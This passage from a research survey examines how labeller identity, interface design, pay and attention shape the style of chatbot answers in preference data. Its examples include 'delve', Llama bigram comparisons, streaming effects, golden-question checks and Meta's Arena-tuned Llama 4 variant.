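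The task itself could produce a preference for certain words in people of any age or country. Someone who skims unfamiliar medical abstracts, for example, may take a word such as "multifaceted" as a sign of expertise. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records where labellers look as they compare two answers. In one example, about flavouring beef patties, a labeller chose an answer that included an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, and their gaze concentrated on that remark. The example shows how unusual wording can attract attention, but not that it affected the choice.

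The participants may also have learned to like these words from chatbots. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became more frequent in both soon after ChatGPT's release, and the analysis attributes the rise to the model. People recruited for Juzek and Ward's experiment had probably read a lot of AI-written text. The models' style might therefore have caused their preferences, whereas the conjecture requires labellers to have preferred these words before the models used them.

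Researchers could separate the effect of identity from that of the task by showing the same pairs to people in several countries. In each country, some participants could rate many pairs quickly while others read a few slowly. Such a study would have to be large. If Nigerian readers chose word-rich versions 52.4% of the time and American readers 50%, researchers would need about 6,800 ratings from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every rating were independent.

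A single group of labellers is also a less likely cause when many different models share the same habits. *Antislop* (2025) tested 67 models and reports that "flickered" is among the 120 most overused words in 98.5% of them, and "muttered" in 82.1%. These words are typical of fiction rather than Nigerian business English. Models from different companies could share habits because the companies hire from the same labelling firms, but also because the models trained on similar web text or on one another's outputs. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* also reports words typical of AI writing, checked against 1,437 abstracts written by models from three providers. Nigerian English could have influenced Korean vocabulary only indirectly, for example if the models carried habits over from English.

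### Llama before and after Remotasks closed in Nigeria

In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for the influence of Nigerian labellers in the models themselves. On 7 March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, Scale AI's labelling platform. Meta released Llama 2 before this, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerian labellers worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, the two models' English might differ in how closely it resembles Nigerian English. Chooi left out Llama 3 because Meta released it only about six weeks after the workers lost access.

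Chooi infers that Nigerian labellers worked on Llama 2, but has no record of who labelled the data. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, a popular supplier in which Meta later bought a 49% stake. Llama 3.1 came out only four and a half months after the closure, so it could include labels from before then.

Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models answer the same two sets of standard test prompts, and counted every bigram, or pair of neighbouring words, in the answers. The comparison texts were a large sample of US English and about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English. The difference between two sets of bigram frequencies, P and Q, is their Jensen–Shannon distance:

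distance(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M) ), where M = (P + Q) / 2

M is the average of the two distributions, and the sums run over all bigrams. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts have no bigram in common. If one writer uses "it is" 75% of the time and "it was" the rest, and another does the reverse, the distance between their distributions is about 0.43.

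| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | US distance minus Nigerian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

A higher number in the last column means a model is closer to Nigerian English relative to US English. Post-training raised this number by 0.0033 for Llama 2, which presumably had Nigerian labellers, and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, which presumably did not. Subtracting the second change from the first gives a difference-in-differences of 0.0049, which excludes any effect that post-training has on both models equally.

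Post-training moved both models further from the Nigerian texts. Llama 2 moved away from Nigerian English by 0.0033 and from US English by 0.0066, so Chooi's statement that it "moved toward Nigerian English" is true only relative to US English.

The two reference collections differ in more than nationality. Both base models are closer to the Nigerian texts than to the US texts by 0.0149, although Chooi describes their training text as mostly US English. This gap is more than four times the change that post-training made to Llama 2. Genre is a likely cause, and Chooi names it as a key limitation. The phrases that best link Llama 3.1 with the US texts include "i was", "and then" and "trying to", which are common in stories and personal writing. Those that best link Llama 2 with the Nigerian texts include "of the", "should be" and "such as", which suit reports and essays from any country.

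Contractions provide more specific evidence. "It's a" and "it's not" are on the list for Llama 3.1 and the US texts, while "it is" and "is not" are on the list for Llama 2 and the Nigerian texts. Chooi notes that many Nigerians learn English mainly at school, where formal usage is a sign of education, but also cites a survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing. Labellers may be of similar age. Chooi argues that a general tendency of post-training towards formality would have affected both models. Other changes at Meta could still explain the difference, such as new instructions to labellers or more conversational example answers. The models also differ in size (13 billion parameters for Llama 2 and 8 billion for Llama 3.1).

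The counts for "delve" are too small to settle the original question:

| Text | Bigrams containing "delve" | Rate per million bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12.5 |
| US English | 22 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 12 | 49 |

The Nigerian rate is about four times the US rate, as Hern's explanation requires, but it is based on five bigrams. These may represent even fewer separate uses, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams. Post-training multiplied the rate by eight in Llama 2 and by six in Llama 3.1, but one more "delve" from Llama 2's base model would have halved its increase. After post-training, Llama 3.1 used the word more often than Llama 2, although Meta released it after the closure. Both post-trained models also used "delve" at least twice as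 often as the Nigerian texts do, so copying Nigerian usage would not fully explain their rates.

Chooi does not claim to have settled the matter and proposes better tests. Remotasks closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines, so a similar analysis could check whether models moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. A more convincing test would be to take copies of one base model, give them the same example answers, and train each on preferences from a different English-speaking population.

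### Different tastes within one group of labellers

Labellers who do the same task for the same project can also disagree about format. Community Alignment identifies its labellers by number, and many of them rated enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate individual tastes. Using the features that their method had found in the answers, they gave each labeller a separate weight for each feature:

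P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βₐ·z + γ·l)

The formula is the same as for a whole dataset, except that βₐ is the weight for labeller a alone. Movva and colleagues assume that these weights follow a bell curve. For prose instead of lists, the curve has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so the typical labeller prefers lists. From the part of the curve above zero, they estimate that 18% of labellers prefer paragraphs. This estimate comes from the fitted curve rather than a count of people, so it depends on tastes following a bell curve.

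No other feature divided the labellers as much. The next largest standard deviation was 0.22, for drafting a requested text as plain prose instead of an outline or letter template. The average labeller disliked this too, but the fitted curve implies that about 13% preferred it. When the researchers split the labellers into two random halves, both halves produced similar rankings of the most divisive features. Movva and colleagues note that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) had already found response style divisive in other datasets.

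Some of this variation is demographic. Labellers' preference for prose or lists varied with their age, education and gender, and their preference about templates varied with their country. Movva and colleagues report the statistical significance of these differences, but not their size or which groups preferred which format. Like Juzek and Ward's chi-square test, their test doesn't account for individual labellers, so a few prolific people with strong tastes could make a whole group look different. It also covers only conversations in English.

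Country may therefore affect taste in format, but a labeller's past choices are much more informative than their country. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of a labeller's past conversations to adjust the weight for paragraphs and lists. This raised the AUC of their predictions for that person's other choices by up to 1.1 percentage points. The improvement is small, but it came from adjusting a single feature.

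RLHF and DPO, as usually applied, learn one set of preferences from everyone's combined labels. A model trained on Community Alignment would therefore learn to favour lists, even for the minority who prefer paragraphs. Selecting labellers who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could make that minority even smaller among the labellers.

### Experts and crowd workers

Labellers also differ in expertise. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compares how experts and crowd workers judge answers that vary in length and correctness. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since companies have come to rely more on professional labellers.

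The results use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. When crowd workers judged accuracy, short answers with several major factual errors scored 955 and correct short answers scored 963. An 8-point lead gives the correct answer about a 51% chance of winning, so these workers hardly distinguished between the two. Experts were good at spotting factual errors, though they missed some. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes.

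When judging helpfulness, however, experts preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd workers did. A developer who hires experts may therefore get more accurate labels but also longer chosen responses. The experts may have valued the extra information, as the summarisation researchers in Nath and colleagues' study seem to have done, but helpfulness ratings alone are not enough to confirm this.

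Expertise may also affect taste in words. Most of Juzek and Ward's participants were probably not medical researchers, so they may have had little basis for judging an abstract's content. If medical researchers in the same countries saw the 30 pairs and did not prefer the word-rich versions, unfamiliarity with the subject would explain the original result better than dialect would.

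## Interface and instructions: experiments on how the question is put

Labellers comparing the same answers may choose differently when a collector changes the question or the screen. Researchers have tested several such changes, but few of their experiments measure style. Most measure whether labellers agree with one another or notice factual errors, which doesn't tell a developer whether a new screen makes labellers choose longer answers or answers with more lists.

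### Scoring answers singly or comparing them in pairs

Some collectors have labellers score each answer separately, then infer a preference from the two scores. Others show both answers together and ask which is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two methods produce the same preferences. The study used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and 26 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Half the workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, while the other half compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three.

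| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. For 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a preference, and for 14.2% they favoured opposite answers. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and preferences would have matched for about 33% of pairs.

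Much of this disagreement probably comes from the workers rather than the methods. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between one worker's comparisons and the combined comparisons of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called the pair equal, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45/2, or about 63%, so changing the method produced about as much disagreement as changing the worker. The method may still have had some effect, because the table compares two combined judgments, which should be more reliable than one worker's.

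The experiment found no preference for length under either method. In the comparisons, chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and the scores given to individual responses did not rise with length. However, Alpaca's answers could not exceed 128 tokens, so annotators had no long responses to choose.

The paper's evidence about dense writing is contradictory. Its abstract describes a case in which workers scored denser answers higher but put accuracy first when comparing answers. In an example in the main text, workers who compared two answers chose the dense one and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the dense one down.

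The method also affected how people judged finished models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored answers singly, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively, so the comparison-trained model no longer had an advantage.

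### One overall judgment or separate criteria

An overall choice can combine conflicting judgments. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 35 labellers each compared 30 pairs of conversations by human and AI tutors on four separate criteria. One labeller preferred the AI tutor in 27 pairs for how it guided the student, but in only 12 for conciseness. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also used separate criteria and found that readers favoured AI-edited scientific texts most for clarity and excitement.

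Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave the same 900 answers to two groups of crowd workers to see what an overall score leaves out. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other marked which of ten types of error each answer contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect.

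Asking about accuracy directly did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively and hid these instructions from the workers. They also checked some answers for errors themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by workers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
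| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The workers' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so assertive wording apparently influenced them even when they were explicitly asked about accuracy.

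The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers checked 300 answers for factual errors, spread over five writing instructions, so each row of the table covers about 60 answers or fewer. The gap between workers and researchers was about 16 points without an instruction and 22 with the authoritative one, a difference that could easily be chance. The contrast with the 5-point gap for cautious answers is harder to attribute to chance, but the instructions changed more than tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims. An experiment that kept the claims fixed and changed only words such as "perhaps" and "certainly" would give a clearer result.

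Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues note that this could mean either that labellers reward an assertive tone or that they perceive good answers as more assertive.

Labellers may carry their general impression of an answer into their judgments of specific qualities. One study included answers written for a different prompt as an attention check. Labellers marked more factual errors in these answers, although they had been told to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Their judgments of formatting and repetition did not show the same effect. Asking about each quality separately may therefore work better for visible features of style than for accuracy, which takes effort to check.

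Checking an answer for listed errors may also influence the overall judgment that follows. The InstructGPT contractors ticked boxes for faults before ranking the answers. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, overall scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors when workers had just checked for those errors. The researchers interpret this as priming. But the same workers supplied both the error marks and these scores, which could also explain the stronger correlation, since one person's judgments of an answer usually agree with each other better than two people's do. The models' average scores changed little, by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale.

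### Position on the screen and the option of a tie

Labellers may favour an answer because it comes first or last. If A is the first answer shown, an analyst can allow for this by adding a constant c to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c)

A positive c favours the first answer, and a negative c favours the second. *DIAL* (2026) describes this kind of extension in a study of AI judges, whose verdicts can change when two answers swap places.

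AI judges differ in which answer position they favour. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that most of the models it tested favoured the first answer. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI labeller favoured the second. It agreed with people's choices 63.0% of the time when the answer they preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. If both orders were equally common, this labeller would choose the second answer about 53% of the time.

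No published experiment appears to have swapped the order of chatbot answers for human labellers. The comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' study give a weak hint of a position effect. When workers did not call a pair equal, they chose the second answer 53.7% of the time, but this could be chance, and it would reflect position only if the numbering matched the order on the screen.

Random ordering keeps position bias from being mistaken for a style preference, but it does not remove the bias. Suppose labellers prefer lists to prose 70% of the time, but in a tenth of pairs they pick whichever answer is on the left. With random ordering, lists would win 68% of the time. If one model wrote more lists and its answers always appeared on the left, the data would exaggerate the preference for lists.

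A tie option may matter more for style, because labellers who have to choose between equally good answers may go by appearance. Suppose they consider 300 of 1,000 pairs equal and choose the answer with more lists in 55% of the other 700. If they also had to decide the 300, and chose the answer with more lists in 65% of them, the overall rate would rise to 58%. A direct test would offer a tie option to a random half of the labellers, but again no published experiment appears to have done this.

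Existing studies show only that the use of ties varies widely. In Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, workers called 30.9% of pairs equal. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* told labellers to choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary, and the first five labellers listed chose it in five of their 600 judgments. The instruction may have discouraged ties, but the two studies also compared different texts.

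### Rendered Markdown and plain text

A chatbot website usually turns Markdown into headings, bullet points and bold text. A labelling tool that shows the raw text would display hash signs and asterisks instead, so the same answer could look more cluttered there. In Arena, the answer with more Markdown won about 60% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how people would have voted on the raw text.

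No published experiment appears to have shown people the same chatbot answers with and without the Markdown rendered. Such an experiment would be simple to run by randomly assigning half the labellers to each version. If raw text lowered the more formatted answer's win rate from 60% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,500 independent ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. When collectors do not record how their tool displayed Markdown, analysts cannot tell whether labellers disliked lists or the raw asterisks that mark them.

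### Answers that unfold and answers that appear at once

Chatbots normally stream an answer, showing the words as the model writes them. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the best recent experiment on how answers are displayed, studied a change to this on compar:IA, the French government's arena. From March 2026, when a visitor's opening prompt matched one that a model had already answered, the site randomly either streamed a new answer from that model or showed its stored answer in a fraction of a second.

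For the same prompt, showing a stored answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4, ties excluded). Differences in the text don't explain this, because the 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways had an average win rate of 57% when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters still gave reasons about content, calling the same text less complete, and more often superficial or incorrect, when it appeared at once.

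Chen and colleagues suggest that visitors may give credit for work they can see happening, or may find text easier to follow as it unfolds. The votes are consistent with both explanations. In either case, delivery affects which answer wins, but it creates an apparent style preference only if it is correlated with style. For example, if a site stored answers mainly from models that write short prose, its voters would appear to dislike short prose.

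Among streamed answers, waiting longer made little difference to the vote. The researchers tested this using delays caused by busy servers in 324,029 conversations. Answers that took longer than usual for their length did not win detectably more often, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait. Waiting time is therefore unlikely to explain much of any preference for long answers in arena votes. It did affect which conversations the site collected, because visitors were less likely to ask a second question after a slow first exchange.

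Laboratory studies of delay give mixed results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin, after which the words appeared at the same speed for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), slower replies made virtual agents seem less competent, and 31 of 54 participants preferred the agents with the shortest delay, 1.5 seconds. People may expect a quick reply in conversation but accept a pause when they ask for help with writing. Participants in these studies rated the assistants they had used instead of choosing between two answers to the same prompt, so the results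 may not apply to preference pairs.

### Displayed information, training and wording in a driving game

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose. Participants watched pairs of short paths through a game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for a coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone these rules, then steered some participants towards judging a path by the points earned on the part shown, and others towards judging it by the quality of its decisions. The two standards can conflict when the vehicle drives away from its destination to pick up coins, which may earn more points on the part shown but is a worse decision than heading for the destination.

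| Change | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Train people to use the standard | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | 10 | Significant shift | No clear shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | Slight, not significant |

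The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked some people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, this question significantly moved choices towards good decisions, which was not the intended standard. Collectors should therefore test a new wording before relying on it.

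The wording results are weaker evidence than their statistical significance suggests, because each person labelled 50 pairs and the researchers' tests treat all the labels as independent. Juzek and Ward's chi-square test did the same.

As with paths, people with the same information and goals can label text differently when a collector draws their attention to a different standard. The effect sizes do not carry over to text, because participants had learned explicit rules for scoring paths, and labellers have no such rules for prose. The researchers also note that most preference training for language models treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between their standards. Their results may be more relevant to long tasks in which an AI system takes many steps. A comparable experiment on style could show labellers each answer's word count, or replace "Which answer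 do you prefer?" with "Which answer would you rather read on a phone?"

### Preferences that may not exist before the question

Experiments of this kind assume that labellers have preferences that an interface can reveal well or badly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels reflect no settled preference. They distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent.

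The argument draws on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change survey results, which is a reason to take ties seriously in preference data.

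Psychologists have also found that the way a question is asked affects the preferences people express. People sometimes choose one option over another but rate the other higher. This resembles the reversals between comparisons and scores in Bansal and colleagues' data. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in PRISM, whose participants rated answers on a sliding 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a participant's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Since they selected cases with large differences, these numbers do not show how common non-attitudes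 are in PRISM as a whole.

The varying scores for the greeting may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM showed answers from up to four models at once, so a participant could reasonably have scored the same greeting high beside poor answers and low beside better ones. The score would then depend on the other answers shown, but this wouldn't mean that the participant had no preference.

PluriHarms, which collected ratings of how harmful prompts are, compared prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One labeller gave 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another wording of it. These results are about judgments of harm, so they don't show whether a preference for bullet points is equally unstable.

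Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question, and that labellers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. They are most concerned about questions on values or unfamiliar subjects, where labellers may have no settled view.

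Some style preferences seem stable, however. In Community Alignment, a labeller's past choices between lists and prose helped predict their later ones, which would not happen if labellers made up a new preference each time. Collectors could test this directly by showing a labeller the same pair again some weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order.

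## Pay, effort and attention

Labellers with settled tastes may still choose differently if they don't read both answers. One proposed explanation for long, heavily formatted chatbot answers is that the way labellers earn money encourages them to hurry:

1. Reading two long answers takes time.
2. A labeller who earns a fixed sum per comparison makes more per hour by spending less time on each.
3. To save time, the labeller reads only part of the answers.
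4. The labeller then chooses by what is visible at a glance, such as length, headings or words that sound expert.

Good evidence shows that people hired to compare texts are often inattentive, but the evidence that haste makes them choose longer or more heavily formatted answers is much weaker.

### How long careful reading takes

To find participants who had answered too fast in their experiment on overused words, Juzek and Ward took a rule from earlier research for the least time in which a person can physically read a text:

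minimum time in seconds = 0.225 + 0.025 × number of characters

Chosen responses in HelpSteer3-Preference average 389 tokens, or about 1,560 characters at four characters per token. Two responses of that length take at least 78 seconds to read, and the average prompt adds another 57 seconds. Two average replies from Anthropic Helpful take about 12 seconds, so its labellers had less to gain from skimming.

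Suppose a labeller earned 50 cents for each HelpSteer3-sized comparison. Reading everything would take at least 135 seconds, so a labeller who did so would earn at most about $13 an hour. One who decided after 30 seconds would earn $60. An hourly wage removes this incentive to rush, unless the employer also sets a quota. Anthropic's researchers found it easier to encourage careful conversations with hourly pay.

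Many of Juzek and Ward's participants did not read closely. Two items contained a sentence telling them to click the left button, and 158 of the 400 recruits failed this check. The researchers removed another 18 people for answering too fast, and many of the 158 would also have failed on speed. These rules were lenient, since someone who clicked at random would pass both of these items a quarter of the time, and a rating counted as too fast only if it took less than 40% of the minimum reading time, or roughly 15 seconds for two 105-word abstracts.

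Inattention may be less common in commercial labelling, where a company can stop giving work to people who fail its checks. Failed checks also don't show what inattentive people prefer. Comparing the choices of people who failed with those of people who passed would be an easy way to test whether inattention strengthens the preference for ornate words.

### Careless labels can hide a preference for length

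Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the effort of labellers whose task has no correct answer. They assume that a labeller considers a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random:

P(A preferred to B) = η·p + (1 − η)·½

Here p is the probability that a careful labeller would choose A. Carelessness of this kind moves every preference towards 50%. If careful labellers chose the longer answer 65% of the time and η were 0.6, the chosen-longer rate would be 59%, so the data would understate their preference for longer answers.

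For haste to create a preference for length, hurried labellers would have to choose by appearance instead of at random. A small change to the formula allows for this:

P(longer answer preferred) = η·p + (1 − η)·h

Here p refers to the longer answer, and h is the probability that a hurried labeller picks it. Suppose careful labellers did not care about length (p = 0.5), hurried ones chose the longer answer 80% of the time, and η were 0.7. The chosen-longer rate would again be 59%, which is also the rate in Anthropic Helpful, so we cannot tell from the rate alone how hurried labellers behave. Making everyone read carefully would raise it to 65% if hurried labellers choose at random, but lower it to 50% if they favour the longer answer.

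Some findings suggest that labellers judge answers by appearance. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, and Anthropic's labellers often preferred replies with links that did not work. But the crowd workers may have missed the errors because they lacked expertise rather than because they rushed. A labeller in a hurry might also favour whichever answer is on the left, or the shorter one because it is quicker to read.

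### Checks that reward effort

To reward careful work, a company first has to detect it. The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, the labeller and the expert agree on a pair with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

where pₑ is the probability that the expert chooses A. If p and pₑ are both 0.6, a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and someone tossing a coin agrees 50% of the time. The researchers calculate that even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per person in datasets with many close calls, such as PKU-SafeRLHF.

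They propose showing some pairs to the same labeller twice instead. The probability of getting the same choice both times is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ at 0.02, a fully careful labeller repeats 99% of their choices, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 89%. Someone tossing a coin repeats only half. However, a labeller who always picks the longer answer repeats every choice and looks perfectly careful. This check can detect random clicking, but not the habit that would bias a dataset's style.

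Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two ways of linking pay to such checks. One is a bonus for passing a threshold, which encourages labellers to do little more than they need to pass. The other is pay that rises steadily with the share of consistent labels. As the number of checked pairs n grows, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay. Raising n from 100 to 400 would reduce the loss to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and 25% with rising pay. These results come from a mathematical model, and real labellers may not behave as it assumes.

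Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested another kind of check on annotators, in which a company mixes pairs with a clear answer, called golden questions, in with ordinary ones. The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific and asked them which answer was safer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The golden questions looked like the others for half of the participants, while for the other 45 they included a sentence saying which answer to select.

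| Golden questions | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Said which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Accuracy means agreement with the dataset's own labels on the other seven pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that disguised questions identify careful labellers better, but the evidence is weak. The gaps differ by only 4 points, or about 0.3 of a question per person, which could easily be chance with groups this small. One of the added sentences also told people to select a reply explaining how to make an ex feel bad. Anyone who ignored it and chose the safer reply failed the check despite doing the actual task. Because everyone had the same bonus, the experiment cannot show whether it improved anyone's work.

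Neither paper measured style, but the lengths of the answers in the two golden questions give some idea of how well they would detect a labeller who goes by length. The safer answer has 86 words against 73 in one question, and 72 against 75 in the other. A labeller who always chose the longer answer would therefore have lost the bonus, but only because of a three-word difference in the second question. Liu, Cai and colleagues selected the questions by a reward model's confidence, and reward models often favour long answers, so this method could easily produce golden questions that such a labeller would pass. Collectors worried about length could include some questions in which the clearly better answer is the shorter one.

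None of these studies both randomised pay and recorded the length or formatting of the chosen answers. An experiment could randomly assign labellers to earn either a fixed sum per comparison or an hourly wage, and give both groups the same pairs. If payment per comparison raised the share of comparisons in which labellers chose the longer answer from 56% to 60%, researchers would need about 2,400 independent ratings per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the share fell towards 50%, that would suggest that hurried labellers choose at random.

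### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Some labellers may save time by letting a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts, then checked their keystrokes and text for signs of chatbot use. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used one.

They caution that the estimate may not apply to tasks less suited to chatbots. A labeller choosing between two answers doesn't have to write anything, but could still use a chatbot to avoid reading them. This would be harder to detect than a machine-written summary, because there would be no text to examine, only the labeller's choice. Golden questions would not help much either, since a capable chatbot would usually get them right. The labels would then reflect the chatbot's preferences, such as GPT-4's preference for longer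 texts, even though the dataset's documentation described them as human.

### What unpaid users want from a vote

Users of forums and arenas have no wage to maximise, so they gain nothing from voting quickly. They also lose nothing by voting carelessly.

Forum users do not have to compare answers. Someone can upvote the first comment that helps or amuses them and leave before reading the rest, which gives early comments an advantage. Jokes have only a small effect in the Reddit data, though, so entertainment is at most a minor influence on those votes.

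Arena visitors may come for free access to chatbots or out of curiosity about new ones. Since they ask their own questions, they have a reason to read at least one answer, but they may not read the other if the first satisfies them. They can also care about the answer for personal reasons, which may be why they rewarded agreement with invalid claims about morality or relationships much more than Anthropic's recruited labellers did. A visitor describing a real quarrel may want reassurance more than a worker who made one up to complete a task.

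Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells paid labelling, argues that Arena voters favour answers that look impressive over correct ones. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, slightly more than the 50% expected from random votes if every vote had picked a winner. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their own paid workers about 37% of the time, but on different material, so the two figures are poor evidence that unpaid voters are less careful. Surge AI's figure would also mean little if most of the votes in its sample were close calls.

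### Developers who tune models for voters

The companies whose models write the answers also have an incentive to seek a high place on Arena's leaderboard, because it is good publicity. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place. LMArena, which ran the site, then released more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model consistently wrote longer and more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

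People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told the press that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had labelled this model experimental.

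The standard version later ranked 32nd. Controlling for style lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and Markdown probably do not explain the whole difference between the two. Emoticons, a friendlier tone or better content could account for the rest. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were very close, so the ranks also exaggerate the difference.

Meta had tried many versions before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on Arena in March 2025 and 10 from Google between January and March. Developers could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

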